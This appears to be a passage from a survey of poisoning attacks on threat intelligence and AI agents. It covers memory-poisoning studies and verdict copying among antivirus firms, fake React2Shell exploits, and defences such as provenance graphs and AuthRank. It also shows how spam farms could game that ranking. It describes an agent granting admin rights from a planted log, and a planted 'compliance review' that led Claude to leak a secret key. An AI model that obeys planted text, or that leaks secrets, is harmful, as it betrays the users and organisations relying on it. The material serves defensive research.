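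An agent can also turn a false claim into a true record. In an example from *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), a help-desk agent investigating a login problem finds a support log entry that describes a user called Bob as a verified administrator. The entry was sent from an outside address. The agent gives Bob administrator rights to test the login and notes in its memory that he has them. The note is accurate, and a later session trusts Bob because of it. Deleting the log entry would not change the note or Bob's rights.

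In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how far planted text spreads through five memory systems. They planted the text once, in something the agent read during an office, travel, banking or messaging task, and then let the agent continue with other tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna and text not tuned to the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs.

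The design of the memory made a large difference. Four of the systems stored the planted text in some form nearly every time, while one that extracts separate facts from each session stored it in only 61% of runs. Another almost always stored it but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations, the planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in one of them. However, they planted instructions, and false facts might have different effects.

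In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to false facts. They replaced part of an agent's genuine history with fabricated records, let the model turn the result into memory, and then gave it multiple-choice decisions. They counted only decisions that the model got right both without a memory and with an uncorrupted one. The fabricated records changed 19.1% of these decisions for Claude Sonnet 5 and 78.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with four other models in between. The scenarios were synthetic, so the figures do not predict how often such an attack would succeed on a working system.

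Pan and colleagues could also change the agent's decisions without false records, by controlling which genuine experiences it kept or the order in which it processed them. Checking whether each entry is true would not catch this. They tried five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best reduced the fabricated records' success rate only from 66.2% to 60.7%. A keyword filter had no effect.

*MemSentry* proposes checking each new entry before it reaches the memory, then accepting it, holding it for a person to review, or quarantining it. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia recommends recording where each memory came from and when, letting unverified ones expire, and having a person approve irreversible actions. He also notes that security researchers, not attackers, have so far done most memory poisoning.

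## False reports in live security feeds: copied malware verdicts and the React2Shell exploits

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers wrote the false text and put it where the system would read it, but live systems have taken in false reports too. Antivirus companies have copied one another's wrong verdicts on harmless files, and in 2010 one company planted such verdicts to see how widely they would spread. In December 2025, people published more than a hundred useless exploits for a serious software flaw called React2Shell. Some misled human experts, but the security companies that studied the exploits do not report any AI-based defence making a wrong decision because of them.

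### How one company's verdict reaches the others

VirusTotal is a website that runs each uploaded file through dozens of antivirus scanners and displays every scanner's verdict. A verdict is a short text, such as `Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl`, that gives the type of malware, the system it runs on and its supposed family. If some scanners flag a file and another company's scanner does not, VirusTotal may also send that company the file as a possible missed detection.

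The company is then supposed to examine the file. But *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post by the antivirus company ESET, reports that antivirus laboratories were already receiving tens of thousands of samples a day and had to automate as much of the work as they could. The simplest automatic rule is to treat a file as malware if a respected competitor does.

Some organisations that compare antivirus products took a similar shortcut. ESET mentions one test that accepted a sample as malicious if four or more scanners flagged it. Such a test rewards a product for agreeing with the others, even when those others are wrong.

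VirusTotal (2025) announced that its verdicts now also appear next to files on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets.

### Kaspersky's harmless files

In early 2010, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab publicised a test of how far companies copied one another. It had created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded the programs to VirusTotal. After ten days, up to 14 other companies also flagged programs from those ten.

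Later accounts differ on the details. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) quotes a Reuters story in which a German computer magazine made only ten files. Kaspersky Lab (2015) confirms that it uploaded 20 harmless files itself, but does not mention the false detections. ESET and Reuters both put the number of companies at 14.

That figure is a maximum. ESET, whose own product flagged none of the files, pointed out that several companies flagged only one or two of them. Another marked all of them, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. ESET also objected that VirusTotal's scanners may behave differently from the products on customers' computers. It added that a company may add a detection automatically and remove it after an analyst checks the file.

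Some scanners may also have flagged the files because their own rules were oversensitive. Such rules should also have flagged some of the ten files without a false detection, so results for those files could have been used to test this, but ESET gives none.

Kaspersky Lab later defended the test as safe because the files were useless as well as harmless, so no customer would miss them. ESET was less sure. It cites a report that at least two products afterwards flagged a "hello world" program, which only displays a greeting, built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET suggests, only as a possibility, that a company had derived a general rule from those files. The false verdicts would then have affected other harmless programs, much as a false link can change unrelated answers in a learned threat graph.

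Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, recalled a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity about three years later, but gave no data. He said Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and told them that the files were clean. Seven products flagged the files anyway, and a week later about half of all products did, although Dr.Web itself had never flagged them.

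### A wrong name that spread

A case involving the antivirus company Panda Security is better documented. In March 2010, Panda published a harmless program that customers could use to check their connection to its cloud service. Panda's servers flagged the program on purpose so that customers would see a response. Symantec's product also marked it as suspicious because few people had it. Then, on 20 March, Kaspersky's product misidentified it as Bredolab, an unrelated malware family.

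Panda Security's *Automated false positives* lists the other scanners that followed, with dates and the names they used. Counting the entries gives:

| Date in 2010 | Scanners that began to flag the file | Of these, number that called it Bredolab |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 March | 2 | 0 |
| 20 March (Kaspersky) | 1 | 1 |
| 24–31 March | 6 | 5 |
| April | 8 | 5 |
| May | 8 | 4 |

The names are better evidence of copying than the number of detections. A scanner might mistakenly flag an unusual file, but 14 scanners are unlikely to have independently chosen the same wrong malware family. Two of them also used Kaspersky's suffix, "djl".

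The 25 entries also represent fewer than 25 separate judgements. Three belong to McAfee and two to Trend Micro. Two other pairs of scanners used identical names, which suggests each pair shared an engine.

By 3 June, Kaspersky had apparently removed its verdict. Panda does not report whether the other companies removed theirs. It notes that products on customers' computers have extra checks, such as lists of known safe files, so some of these products may have left the program alone.

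### What four matching verdicts are worth

A short calculation, with invented figures, gives an idea of how much copying weakens agreement. Suppose that one in every hundred uploaded files is malicious, and that each scanner flags 90% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones. A flag is then 90 times as likely for a malicious file as for a harmless one. The odds that a file is malicious start at 1 to 99, and each independent flag multiplies them by 90:

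```
one flag:                 90 / 99  = 0.91 to 1      → 48% likely to be malicious
four independent flags:   90⁴ / 99 ≈ 660,000 to 1   → 99.9998%
```

Now suppose that the other three companies see the first flag. Each copies it with probability c, and otherwise judges the file for itself. Each extra flag then multiplies the odds by a smaller number:

(c + 0.90(1 − c)) / (c + 0.01(1 − c))

| Chance of copying (c) | Each extra flag multiplies the odds by | Chance that a file with four flags is malicious |
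|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 99.9998% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 86% |
| 100% | 1 | 48% |

Even at 10%, copying raises the chance that the file is harmless from about 1 in 660,000 to 1 in 530. The table also assumes that the first flag was an honest judgement. If an attacker planted it regardless of whether the file was malicious, and everybody copies it, the four flags provide no evidence and the chance that the file is malicious stays at 1%.

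Sharov proposes that each company analyse every file itself and test its detections against a large collection of clean software, though he admits that no collection can be complete. This takes staff and time, and customers would have no protection against new malware until their own supplier had examined it. Copying a correct verdict protects them sooner, so the practice is hard to give up.

### Allegations of sabotage

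A company could use the same weakness to harm its competitors. In the Reuters story *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, published on 14 August 2015, Menn (2015) reported that two former Kaspersky employees accused the company of doing this for years. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and claimed that some products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. Dark Reading's summary of the story, *Reuters* (2015), dates the peak of the alleged campaign to 2009 to 2013.

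According to KrebsOnSecurity's account of the allegations, Kaspersky assigned staff to work out how competitors' software detected malware so that they could make it flag harmless files. The former employees also claimed that the sabotage increased after Kaspersky's public complaints about copying had little effect.

Kaspersky Lab denied ever running such a secret campaign and called the accusations meritless and false. Sharov, a competitor with no obvious reason to defend the company, also doubted the story. The public evidence consists of claims by two anonymous former employees and the company's denial, which is not enough to decide whether the accusations are true.

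Kaspersky Lab's denial contains better evidence that somebody poisoned a live feed on purpose. The company writes that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, which caused false detections at several companies, including Kaspersky. It says antivirus companies met privately at a conference in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew and discuss the motive. In 2015, it still described the culprit as unknown. Kaspersky had an interest in presenting itself as a victim, but it probably would not have invented a meeting that any of its competitors could have denied.

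### Ransomware variants that mostly did not run

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case in which somebody took a sample from a widespread ransomware family and altered it with metame, a public tool that rewrites a program's code. They uploaded the resulting "mutant" files to a malware-sharing platform. Several antivirus companies then classified the files as part of that family, even though most of the files would not run.

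AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, identifies the platform as VirusTotal and credits the discovery to McAfee's research team. One clue was that all the files had the same compile time, which records when a program was built.

MITRE says the files poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models to recognise the family. The wrong or doubtful verdicts were observed, but MITRE seems to have inferred the damage to the models, since it doesn't compare any detector before and after. A scanner may simply have recognised pieces of the original ransomware in the altered files. It's also debatable whether the label was false, because the files did come from that ransomware. MITRE's account doesn't identify the uploader, who may have wanted to poison a detector or only to try out the tool.

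The 2021 team that put fake reports into a security graph cited this case as an example of altered files misleading intrusion detectors. MITRE's narrower account describes how antivirus companies classified files.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues designed an attack that would do what MITRE describes. They point out that machine-learning malware detectors rely heavily on labels from services such as VirusTotal. Their attacker adds a tiny malicious pattern to a legitimate program, which makes antivirus scanners flag it. A detector trained on those labels then learns to treat legitimate programs of this kind as malware. The scanners supply the false label, so the attacker need not control the labelling. This laboratory demonstration does not show that anyone has used the method.

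### React2Shell: a day without a working exploit

The other live case concerns React, a popular library for building web applications. On 3 December 2025, Meta disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, a feature that runs parts of an application on the server. When the server reassembled structured data sent by a visitor's browser, it didn't properly check whether a property belonged to the data or was built into JavaScript. An attacker could use the built-in properties to reach a function that turns text into running code, and take control of the server with one request and no password.

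The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, nicknamed React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10. It is also one of the flaws for which an agent accepted a false write-up in the *Poisoned Playbooks* experiment.

Defenders and attackers both looked for a proof of concept (PoC), code that shows a vulnerability can be exploited. The fix was little help to them because its roughly 700 lines mixed the repair with unrelated changes. Miggo, a security company, believes React's maintainers did this to gain time, and estimates that about 30 hours passed before anyone published attack code that worked.

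People published code during those hours all the same. On 4 December, Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) warned that several supposed exploits were circulating and that nobody had verified any of them. The security company then updated its page as events moved on:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December, 4:30 pm US Eastern time | Rapid7 confirms that a PoC from a researcher called maple3142 works |
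| 5 December, 10 am | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers are exploiting |
| 5 December | Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the flaw, publishes his own PoC |
| 8 December | Rapid7 reports attacks on its decoy servers that use maple3142's technique |

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has people review each public exploit before it enters the company's database. In *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, VulnCheck's Jacob Baines reports that by noon on 10 December the reviewers had approved 128 exploits from the code-sharing site GitHub and blocked another 127. He describes the first wave as almost entirely useless code written by AI, and says real development began with maple3142's proof of concept.

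The 30-hour figure may be slightly too high. VulnCheck's database dates three of the approved exploits to earlier on 4 December, the first about ten hours before Rapid7's confirmation. Either working code existed sooner, or the developers corrected their code after first publishing it.

Baines does not say how many of the 127 were broken, misleading or malicious. Outsiders cannot easily check them, because the public database contains only the approved exploits. VulnCheck also earns money by sorting good exploits from bad. However, a separate survey, Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182*, counted about 145 public exploits and found that most did not trigger the flaw. The two counts probably used different standards. VulnCheck, for instance, approved some tools that only check for the flaw or read a server's settings. By either count, about half or more of the published exploits were useless.

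### How a useless exploit can make a server look safe

Miggo explains why one widely copied fake exploit looked convincing. The exploit tried to make the server run a function from `vm`, a standard JavaScript module that executes code. A server built with Next.js, a common React framework, runs only the functions on a list that the framework generates in advance, under identifiers that are hard to guess. That list does not include `vm`, but the fake came with a demonstration server whose code added the module to the list. The exploit therefore worked in the demonstration but not against a real application.

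A team that runs this exploit against its own unpatched server will see nothing happen, and may conclude that the server is safe and delay patching it. A successful exploit proves that a server is vulnerable, but a failed one is informative only if the same code works on another server known to have the flaw. The demonstration server supplied with the exploit can't be used for this comparison, because the exploit's author built that server to fail. Baines mentions a better target, a GitHub repository that builds a vulnerable application and includes a check for the flaw.

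Trend Micro lists a false "not vulnerable" result among the risks of fake scanners, but gives no example of a team that left a server unpatched because of one. It did find mistaken beliefs in security teams' own assessments. Some teams thought only Next.js was affected. Others thought a firewall would protect them if it blocked requests containing the word `__proto__`, which many published exploits used, but maple3142's exploit works without it. So a genuine exploit can also mislead defenders if they treat it as a full description of the attack.

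Trend Micro's article also wrongly gives the fixed versions of React as 19.0.0 and later, although its own list of affected packages includes 19.0.0, 19.1.0 and 19.2.0. According to Rapid7, the fixes are in 19.0.1, 19.1.2 and 19.2.1. An assistant that retrieved only the passage on fixed versions could tell a team running 19.0.0 that it didn't need to update. No attacker planted this error, and it appears in a detailed analysis from a well-known company, so a filter that looks for dubious sources would probably let it through.

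### Where AI came into it

In the published accounts of React2Shell, AI systems mostly produced false text. Miggo reports that language models misread the patch and wrote plausible attacks that could not work. Researchers at Miggo and at Datadog, a monitoring company, made similar mistakes, following the same suspicious-looking part of the patch to a dead end. The Miggo team rightly doubted the fake exploits when they appeared, but still wondered what it had misunderstood.

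None of the four companies describes a security agent or assistant that reached a wrong conclusion after reading a fake exploit. As with the Pravda network's propaganda, the fact that false text was published doesn't show what any AI system did with it. The companies also give little reason to think that most of the fakes were part of a planned attack. Trend Micro warns that fake tools could steal passwords or install malware, but many of the other fakes look like careless work by people who hadn't tested what they published.

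A defence system that collected every purported React2Shell exploit on GitHub early on 4 December would have taken in mostly useless code and almost no working code to compare it with. Showing that this caused a wrong decision would require a record of what the system retrieved and concluded, and ideally a second run without the fakes. An organisation that had made such a mistake would have little reason to publish that record, so the lack of a case in these accounts is weak evidence that none occurred.

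### Attackers who pretended to be researchers

The government-backed campaign that Google exposed in January 2021 was deliberate, but it targeted people. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, attributes it to North Korea. The attackers posed as security researchers on a blog and several Twitter accounts. The blog carried analyses of vulnerabilities that were already public and guest posts from genuine researchers who didn't know who was behind it.

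The attackers lied about at least one of their results. On 14 January 2021, they posted a video of what they claimed was a working exploit for Windows Defender. Viewers pointed out in the comments that it was fake. The attackers then used a second account to repost the video and insist it was real. Software that counted the two accounts as separate sources would have made the same error as an antivirus company that counts copied verdicts as independent.

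The false claims helped the attackers win researchers' trust. The attackers offered to work with their targets on vulnerabilities, then sent them a software project with hidden malware. Other researchers' computers were infected after they visited the blog, even though Windows and Chrome were up to date. Weidemann could not explain how this happened. Google's later summary, *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023), describes the attackers as using 0-day exploits, which target flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed.

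Neither account mentions false text entering a threat feed or changing an automated defence. Because the blog discussed known flaws and included real researchers' work, much of it may have been accurate, and it might have passed a check for false claims.

The evidence that planted text can control an AI system in a working product is firmer, but the examples come from researchers. A 2026 entry in MITRE's catalogue, for example, covers a version of Anthropic's Claude that developers use to process material on GitHub. In their own test set-up, Microsoft's security researchers planted instructions disguised as a compliance review, and Claude read a secret key and revealed it in altered form. They told Anthropic on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May. MITRE classes the case as an exercise. It is only indirect evidence about threat feeds, because the planted text contained commands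 instead of false intelligence and the product was a tool for programmers.

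## Judging a report by its source: reputation, provenance and citation ranking

In the first hours after Meta disclosed React2Shell, security teams had very little reliable text to compare a published exploit with. But many defences against false reports examine a report's claims, as some of the filters on retrieved text do. Some researchers have instead tried to judge a report by its source, asking who published it, what it draws on and whether later reports build on it.

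### What a check of the content can do

Software can compare a new report with trusted reports on the same subject, if they exist. In *KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a language model picks out at least three key points from a report, covering who attacked, how and when, and splits them into single claims. The system then looks up trusted reports on the same attackers, and the model checks whether they support each claim.

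The researchers tested this on 200 sets of reports, each with one report to verify and four trusted ones about the same attacker group. A language model wrote the false samples, and the researchers checked and edited them. The system reached an F₁ score of 0.981.

It still reached 0.918 without the trusted reports, so the language model could judge most of the claims on its own. Either it knew the 45 attacker groups from its training data, or the fakes were easy to spot. Neither would help much with a group that nobody has written about. The comparisons with rival methods also deserve little weight, because the paper lists two of those methods with F₁ scores higher than both their precision and their recall, which is impossible.

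A reader can also judge a report by its source. Suppose a post claims that Brass Kettle has started attacking a new make of router, and no other text mentions this. The reader can't tell from the post whether the claim is true, but has more reason to believe it if the author has published twenty accurate reports than if the author opened the account yesterday.

### Scoring posts on Reddit

Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, scored posts for credibility before a defence system took them in. Two of the three later helped to write the fake SolarWinds report. They collected 14,500 posts from security forums on Reddit and took a random sample of 2,000. Five graduate students who specialised in cybersecurity labelled the sample as credible or non-credible, and at least three of them judged each post. The researchers kept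 the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough, 953 credible and 253 not. Leaving out the disputed posts probably made the test easier.

One classifier used details about the post and its author:

- For the post, these were its length, age, votes, number of comments and reposts, and the safety rating of any website it linked to.
- For the author, they were the length of the user name, the age of the account, whether the user was verified or a moderator, and "karma", the points that other users' votes bring.

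A second model used only the text. It added up the embeddings of the security terms in a post and compared the result with those of the labelled posts. The researchers then combined the two models' predictions, giving the text slightly more weight, and tested them on equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts:

| Model | Accuracy | Credible posts accepted | Non-credible posts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
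| Post and author details | 58.0% | 55% | 40% |
| Text | 66.9% | 62% | 31% |
| Both | 71.5% | 69% | 26% |

Details about the post and its author were a weak guide by themselves, since guessing would give 50%. Adding them to the text model raised its score by almost five points.

About 21% of posts in the labelled sample were non-credible. If the combined model's error rates held for that mix, it would accept 661 of the 953 credible posts and 66 of the 253 non-credible ones. Only 9% of the accepted posts would be non-credible, but the team would lose nearly a third of the credible ones.

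Khurana and colleagues found that the strongest signs of credibility were older and longer posts, links to well-rated sites, and high karma. An attacker can write long posts, link to the BBC, and build up karma by posting harmlessly for a few months. Favouring older posts also makes the first warning of a new flaw seem less credible. The researchers did not test any posts written to deceive the system.

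They also gave each post a reputation score, although its formula uses only the text. With d_c for the distance from the centre of the credible posts and d_i for the distance from the centre of the non-credible ones, the score is:

s = 1 − d_c / (d_c + d_i)

In one post in the paper, the writer says they have just tried an exploit for an add-on to Joomla, a website builder, and that it works. The post's distances were 0.00697 and 0.02646, which gives a score of 0.79. Someone sharing a useless React2Shell exploit could have written much the same thing.

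Attackers can also take over an account that has a good reputation. Khurana and colleagues cite the 2013 takeover of the Associated Press's Twitter account. The intruders falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama, and US shares briefly lost $136.5 billion. A reputation score based on the account's history would have been high for that message.

### Recording where each fact came from

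An analyst who learns that a source was false a month after its claims entered the graph needs to know which claims came from that source. A score assigned at entry doesn't provide that information. In *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs*, Mitra, Piplai and colleagues added a record of each claim's source to the kind of graph that had accepted the SolarWinds fake. Three of them had also worked on that fake.

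In their design, each report gets its own identifier, and every entity the software extracts from the report is linked to that identifier. The identifier links to the report's web address, which links to the publisher, author, date and type of document. Another link, `wasDerivedFrom`, connects a page to the pages it draws on. In their example, a report by the security company Lookout on the spying campaign Dark Caracal links back to several earlier pages, including blog posts.

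An analyst can then restrict a query to certain sources. The following query, tidied up from the one in the paper, asks for malware that appears in after-action reports (AARs), detailed accounts that professionals write after an incident:

```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  ?x a CKG:Malware ;
     CKG:mentionedIntelligence ?report .
  ?report CKG:mentionedUrl ?page .
  ?page CKG:isTypeOf CKG:AAR . }
```

It returns Dark Caracal and Pegasus, both from reports by Lookout, and would leave out malware that only blogs mention.

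The design has a gap because it records sources for entities but not for the links between them. Suppose a fake report falsely links a real technique to the SolarWinds intruders. Genuine reports already mention both the intruders and the technique, so both have good sources, and the query would accept the false link.

Mitra and colleagues mention earlier work that stores the source as a fourth item beside each link's two entities and its relation. Many graph databases can do this by keeping each report's links in a separate named graph. The SolarWinds query from the 2021 experiment could then exclude the fake post:

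```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  GRAPH ?report { CKG:Solarwinds_hack CKG:uses ?x . }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?report CKG:mentionedUrl CKG:fake_post . } }
```

This would return the two genuine techniques without the two false ones. To withdraw the fake post's links for good, along with those from every page that draws on it, a team could run:

```
DELETE { GRAPH ?report { ?s ?p ?o . } }
WHERE  { ?page CKG:wasDerivedFrom* CKG:fake_post .
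         ?report CKG:mentionedUrl ?page .
         GRAPH ?report { ?s ?p ?o . } }
```

The asterisk makes the database follow `wasDerivedFrom` through zero or more steps. If an independent report also supports a deleted link, that report's copy of the link remains in its own named graph. Mitra and colleagues did not demonstrate such a withdrawal, but their `wasDerivedFrom` links make it possible.

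A team should look at the list of pages before deleting any. Lookout's report, for example, drew on several sources, and most of it would remain sound if one of them were false. The list may also be incomplete, because the software can only record derivations it finds in the text. The antivirus companies that copied Kaspersky's verdict on Panda's test file, for example, did not cite Kaspersky. A developer could use the same records to identify which texts to remove before retraining a model, or which texts to try to make it unlearn.

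The software also reads the author and publisher from the page, where an attacker can write any name. Mitra and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this extraction. Their provenance score depends partly on how often the same author or publisher has appeared in the graph and partly on fixed values of 0.7 for after-action reports and 0.3 for blogs. An attacker could probably raise the score by publishing often and copying the format of an after-action report.

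### Ranking reports by what later reports build on

Jia and colleagues based AuthRank on PageRank, the Google search algorithm that rates a web page by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from highly rated pages. AuthRank rates documents about threats the same way, treating a citation as support for the cited document.

Threat reports often lack explicit citations, and a report may cite an older one only to refute it. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemma 2 27B, compare pairs of documents and rate from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues the older one's discussion. If it does, the system records an inferred citation, always from the newer document to the older, with that rating as its weight. To save time, the model compares only pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.5.

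The authority α of document i is then:

α(i) = (1 − β)/n + β Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) α(j)

Here n is the number of documents, and the first sum covers every document j that cites i. The fraction is the share of j's citation weight that goes to i. The damping factor β is 0.85, so a document passes on 85% of its authority to the documents it cites, and every document also gets a small base amount of authority.

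Take a collection of five documents. Report A is the oldest, B cites A, and C cites both with equal weight. The other two are a fake and the first true report of a new attack, and nobody has cited either:

```
C, uncited:                   0.15 / 5                              = 0.030
B, cited by C:                0.03 + 0.85 × (½ × 0.030)             = 0.043
A, cited by B and C:          0.03 + 0.85 × (½ × 0.030 + 0.043)     = 0.079
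fake report, uncited:         0.15 / 5                              = 0.030
first true report, uncited:   0.15 / 5                              = 0.030
```

The true report and the fake one get the same score, because AuthRank's formula uses only citations and neither report has any. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and note that the first disclosure of a threat matters most. They did not measure how often AuthRank would suppress an honest new report.

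Two adjustments help new documents. The first reduces the authority of old ones. A document keeps its full score for a set period and then loses one percentage point of it a month:

τ = max(0, 1 − 0.01 × months past the period)

Report A would take about 62 months beyond the period to fall to the level of an uncited new report, so this makes little difference in the first week of an attack.

The other adjustment adds the average authority of the author's earlier documents. If A and the first true report had the same author, the report's total would be 0.030 + 0.079 = 0.109, and it would outrank every other document in the example. A researcher new to the collection gets no such addition. Finally, the system rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

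To answer a question from k documents, the system first retrieves the 2k documents most similar to the question. It then sorts them by AuthRank and passes the top k to the language model, along with their scores and instructions to prefer documents with high authority. Jia and colleagues apply similarity and authority in separate steps because a weighted sum of the two could let a barely relevant document with high authority displace a relevant one.

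### How well AuthRank worked

The larger of the two tests used MS MARCO, a set of general questions, with one to five false documents for each question. AuthRank improved accuracy by "about 10-15%" in most cases, but Jia and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The dataset has no authors or dates, so the test used neither adjustment. The researchers also do not explain how they decided which documents were newer, although the direction of every inferred citation depends on it.

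For the security test, they used about 300 excerpts from news, Wikipedia and security companies' reports. They asked five questions about known groups and added ten false passages for each:

| Question | False answer | Top genuine score | Top false score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cozy Bear's country | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | correct |
| What Fancy Bear is | independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | correct |
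| Lazarus Group's targets | education, open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | correct |
| Scattered Spider's purpose | security testing for companies | none retrieved | 0.22 | no answer |
| What "Scattered Spider" means | a desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | correct |

On the fourth question, the first search pass returned only false passages, so sorting them by authority could not recover a genuine document. The model declined to answer because none of the documents had much authority, which is better than repeating the false claim.

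The four correct answers are weak evidence for AuthRank. The paper does not report how the model answered these questions without AuthRank, and a language model may well have learned in training that Cozy Bear is Russian. Jia and colleagues call the five cases illustrative.

In another case, this one tested both with and without AuthRank, an attacker publishes a blog post about a web domain that they plan to use for malware. The post calls the domain a harmless address for software updates and advises readers to suppress alerts about it. Without AuthRank, the model concluded that the domain was benign. With AuthRank, a higher-scoring document ranked first, and the model replied that it didn't know because it lacked reliable sources.

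"Unknown" is the right answer to a lie about a new domain. But an honest blogger who had discovered the plan and warned about the domain would also have had no citations and no history in the collection, so the model would probably have returned "unknown" to an analyst who needed that warning. A team can limit the damage by treating "unknown" as a reason to investigate, since a system that treats it as "no threat" would let the malware through.

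### Fake reports that support one another

Jia and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the ranking. Web spammers learned to manipulate PageRank long ago. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, analysed "spam farms", groups of pages that exist to raise the rank of one target, and reported that spammers already used all the techniques they described. In the best arrangement, k supporting pages link to the target and the target links back to them. With no links from outside, the target's score is:

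p = (ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

The damping factor is c and the number of pages is N. With c = 0.85 and ten supporting pages, the target scores about 34 times as much as a page that nobody links to.

Much of this comes from the links back to the supporting pages, which keep authority circulating inside the farm. AuthRank's date rule blocks such loops, since an older report can't cite a newer one. An attacker can still publish one fake and then k later fakes that cite only the first. If nothing else cites any of them, the first one's authority is (0.15/n)(1 + 0.85k).

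The attacker need not write any citations at all. AuthRank infers them from overlap, so a series of fakes that tell the same story could produce them automatically. The table compares these arrangements, in multiples of an uncited document's score. The last column assumes that every fake cites all earlier ones with equal weight:

| Supporting fakes | Ordinary PageRank, links both ways | AuthRank, all cite the first | AuthRank, each cites all earlier ones |
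|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 34 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 95 | 26.5 | 19.5 |

The date rule therefore weakens a spam farm by a factor of about 3.6 or more but does not stop it. In the five-document example, report A had 2.6 times the authority of an uncited report. An attacker could give a fake report the same score by adding two more fakes that repeat it, because the three would have the same citation pattern as A, B and C. The attacker would need more fakes in a large collection, where genuine reports have many citations, but a language model can write thirty in an afternoon.

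These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. Real scores would depend on how Gemma rated each pair and on the age and author adjustments. The author adjustment could help the attacker, since a fake with high authority raises the authority of the next fake under the same name.

A fake report may also gain authority from honest ones. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe spammers who collect links from outside their link farm, such as from unmoderated message boards. In AuthRank, an attacker could publish early and mix one false claim with many true ones, so that later genuine reports on the same attack appear to continue the discussion the fake began. Jia and colleagues found wrong connections between genuine and malicious documents, largely because the malicious ones contained correct facts.

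They suggest two countermeasures for future work. One is to require agreement from several authors, although one person can write under several names, as the attackers who posed as security researchers did on Twitter. The other is to give the basic amount of authority only to documents by a small set of verified authors. A farm of fake documents that no trusted document cites would then score zero however large it grew. If an unknown researcher published the first true report of a threat, it would also score zero until a trusted document cited it.

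### What a signature proves

All these methods assume the system knows who published a report. A digital signature can establish this more firmly than a name on a web page. The publisher's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the text and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since.

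A signed feed would stop Brass Kettle from publishing under Lookout's name or altering Lookout's reports on their way to customers, but it wouldn't stop a signer from being wrong. Kaspersky could have validly signed its verdict that Panda's test file was Bredolab, and Brass Kettle could validly sign the posts on its own blog. An attacker who steals a company's secret key can also sign false reports as that company.

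The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document recommends signatures but quotes a warning that signed information about a file's origin does not by itself show whether the content is true. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the agencies encourage defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, so it is advisory.

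The guidance has ten recommended practices. Several are ordinary data security, such as encryption, access controls and secure deletion. Those that bear most on false reports are:

- Use data from authoritative sources as far as possible, and log the path that the data takes through the system.
- Keep the record of origins in a signed ledger to which people can add entries but whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed.
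- Check hashes to detect data that has changed in storage or on the way.
- Have the person who revises a dataset sign the new version.

With such a ledger, a team that discovered a false report could trace where it had gone. Hashes also protect against attackers who buy expired domains, because the new owner's page won't match the hash of the original. According to the NSA document, such an attack can cost as little as $60 for one dataset. But a page that was already false when it was hashed will still match its hash.

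The agencies consider lists of trusted domains insufficient for text crawled from the open web and recommend relying on consensus. Their example is a developer who uses an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. In threat intelligence, this approach would exclude a new warning that only one company has published. It could also admit a false claim that many sites have copied, as happened with the antivirus verdicts. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

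The agencies also offer a rule for telling an attack from a model's natural ageing. A slow decline in performance suggests that the world has changed since training, while a sudden drop suggests poisoning. The rule would not have worked well on the tweet classifier that Shafee and colleagues poisoned, because its performance declined only slowly at first.

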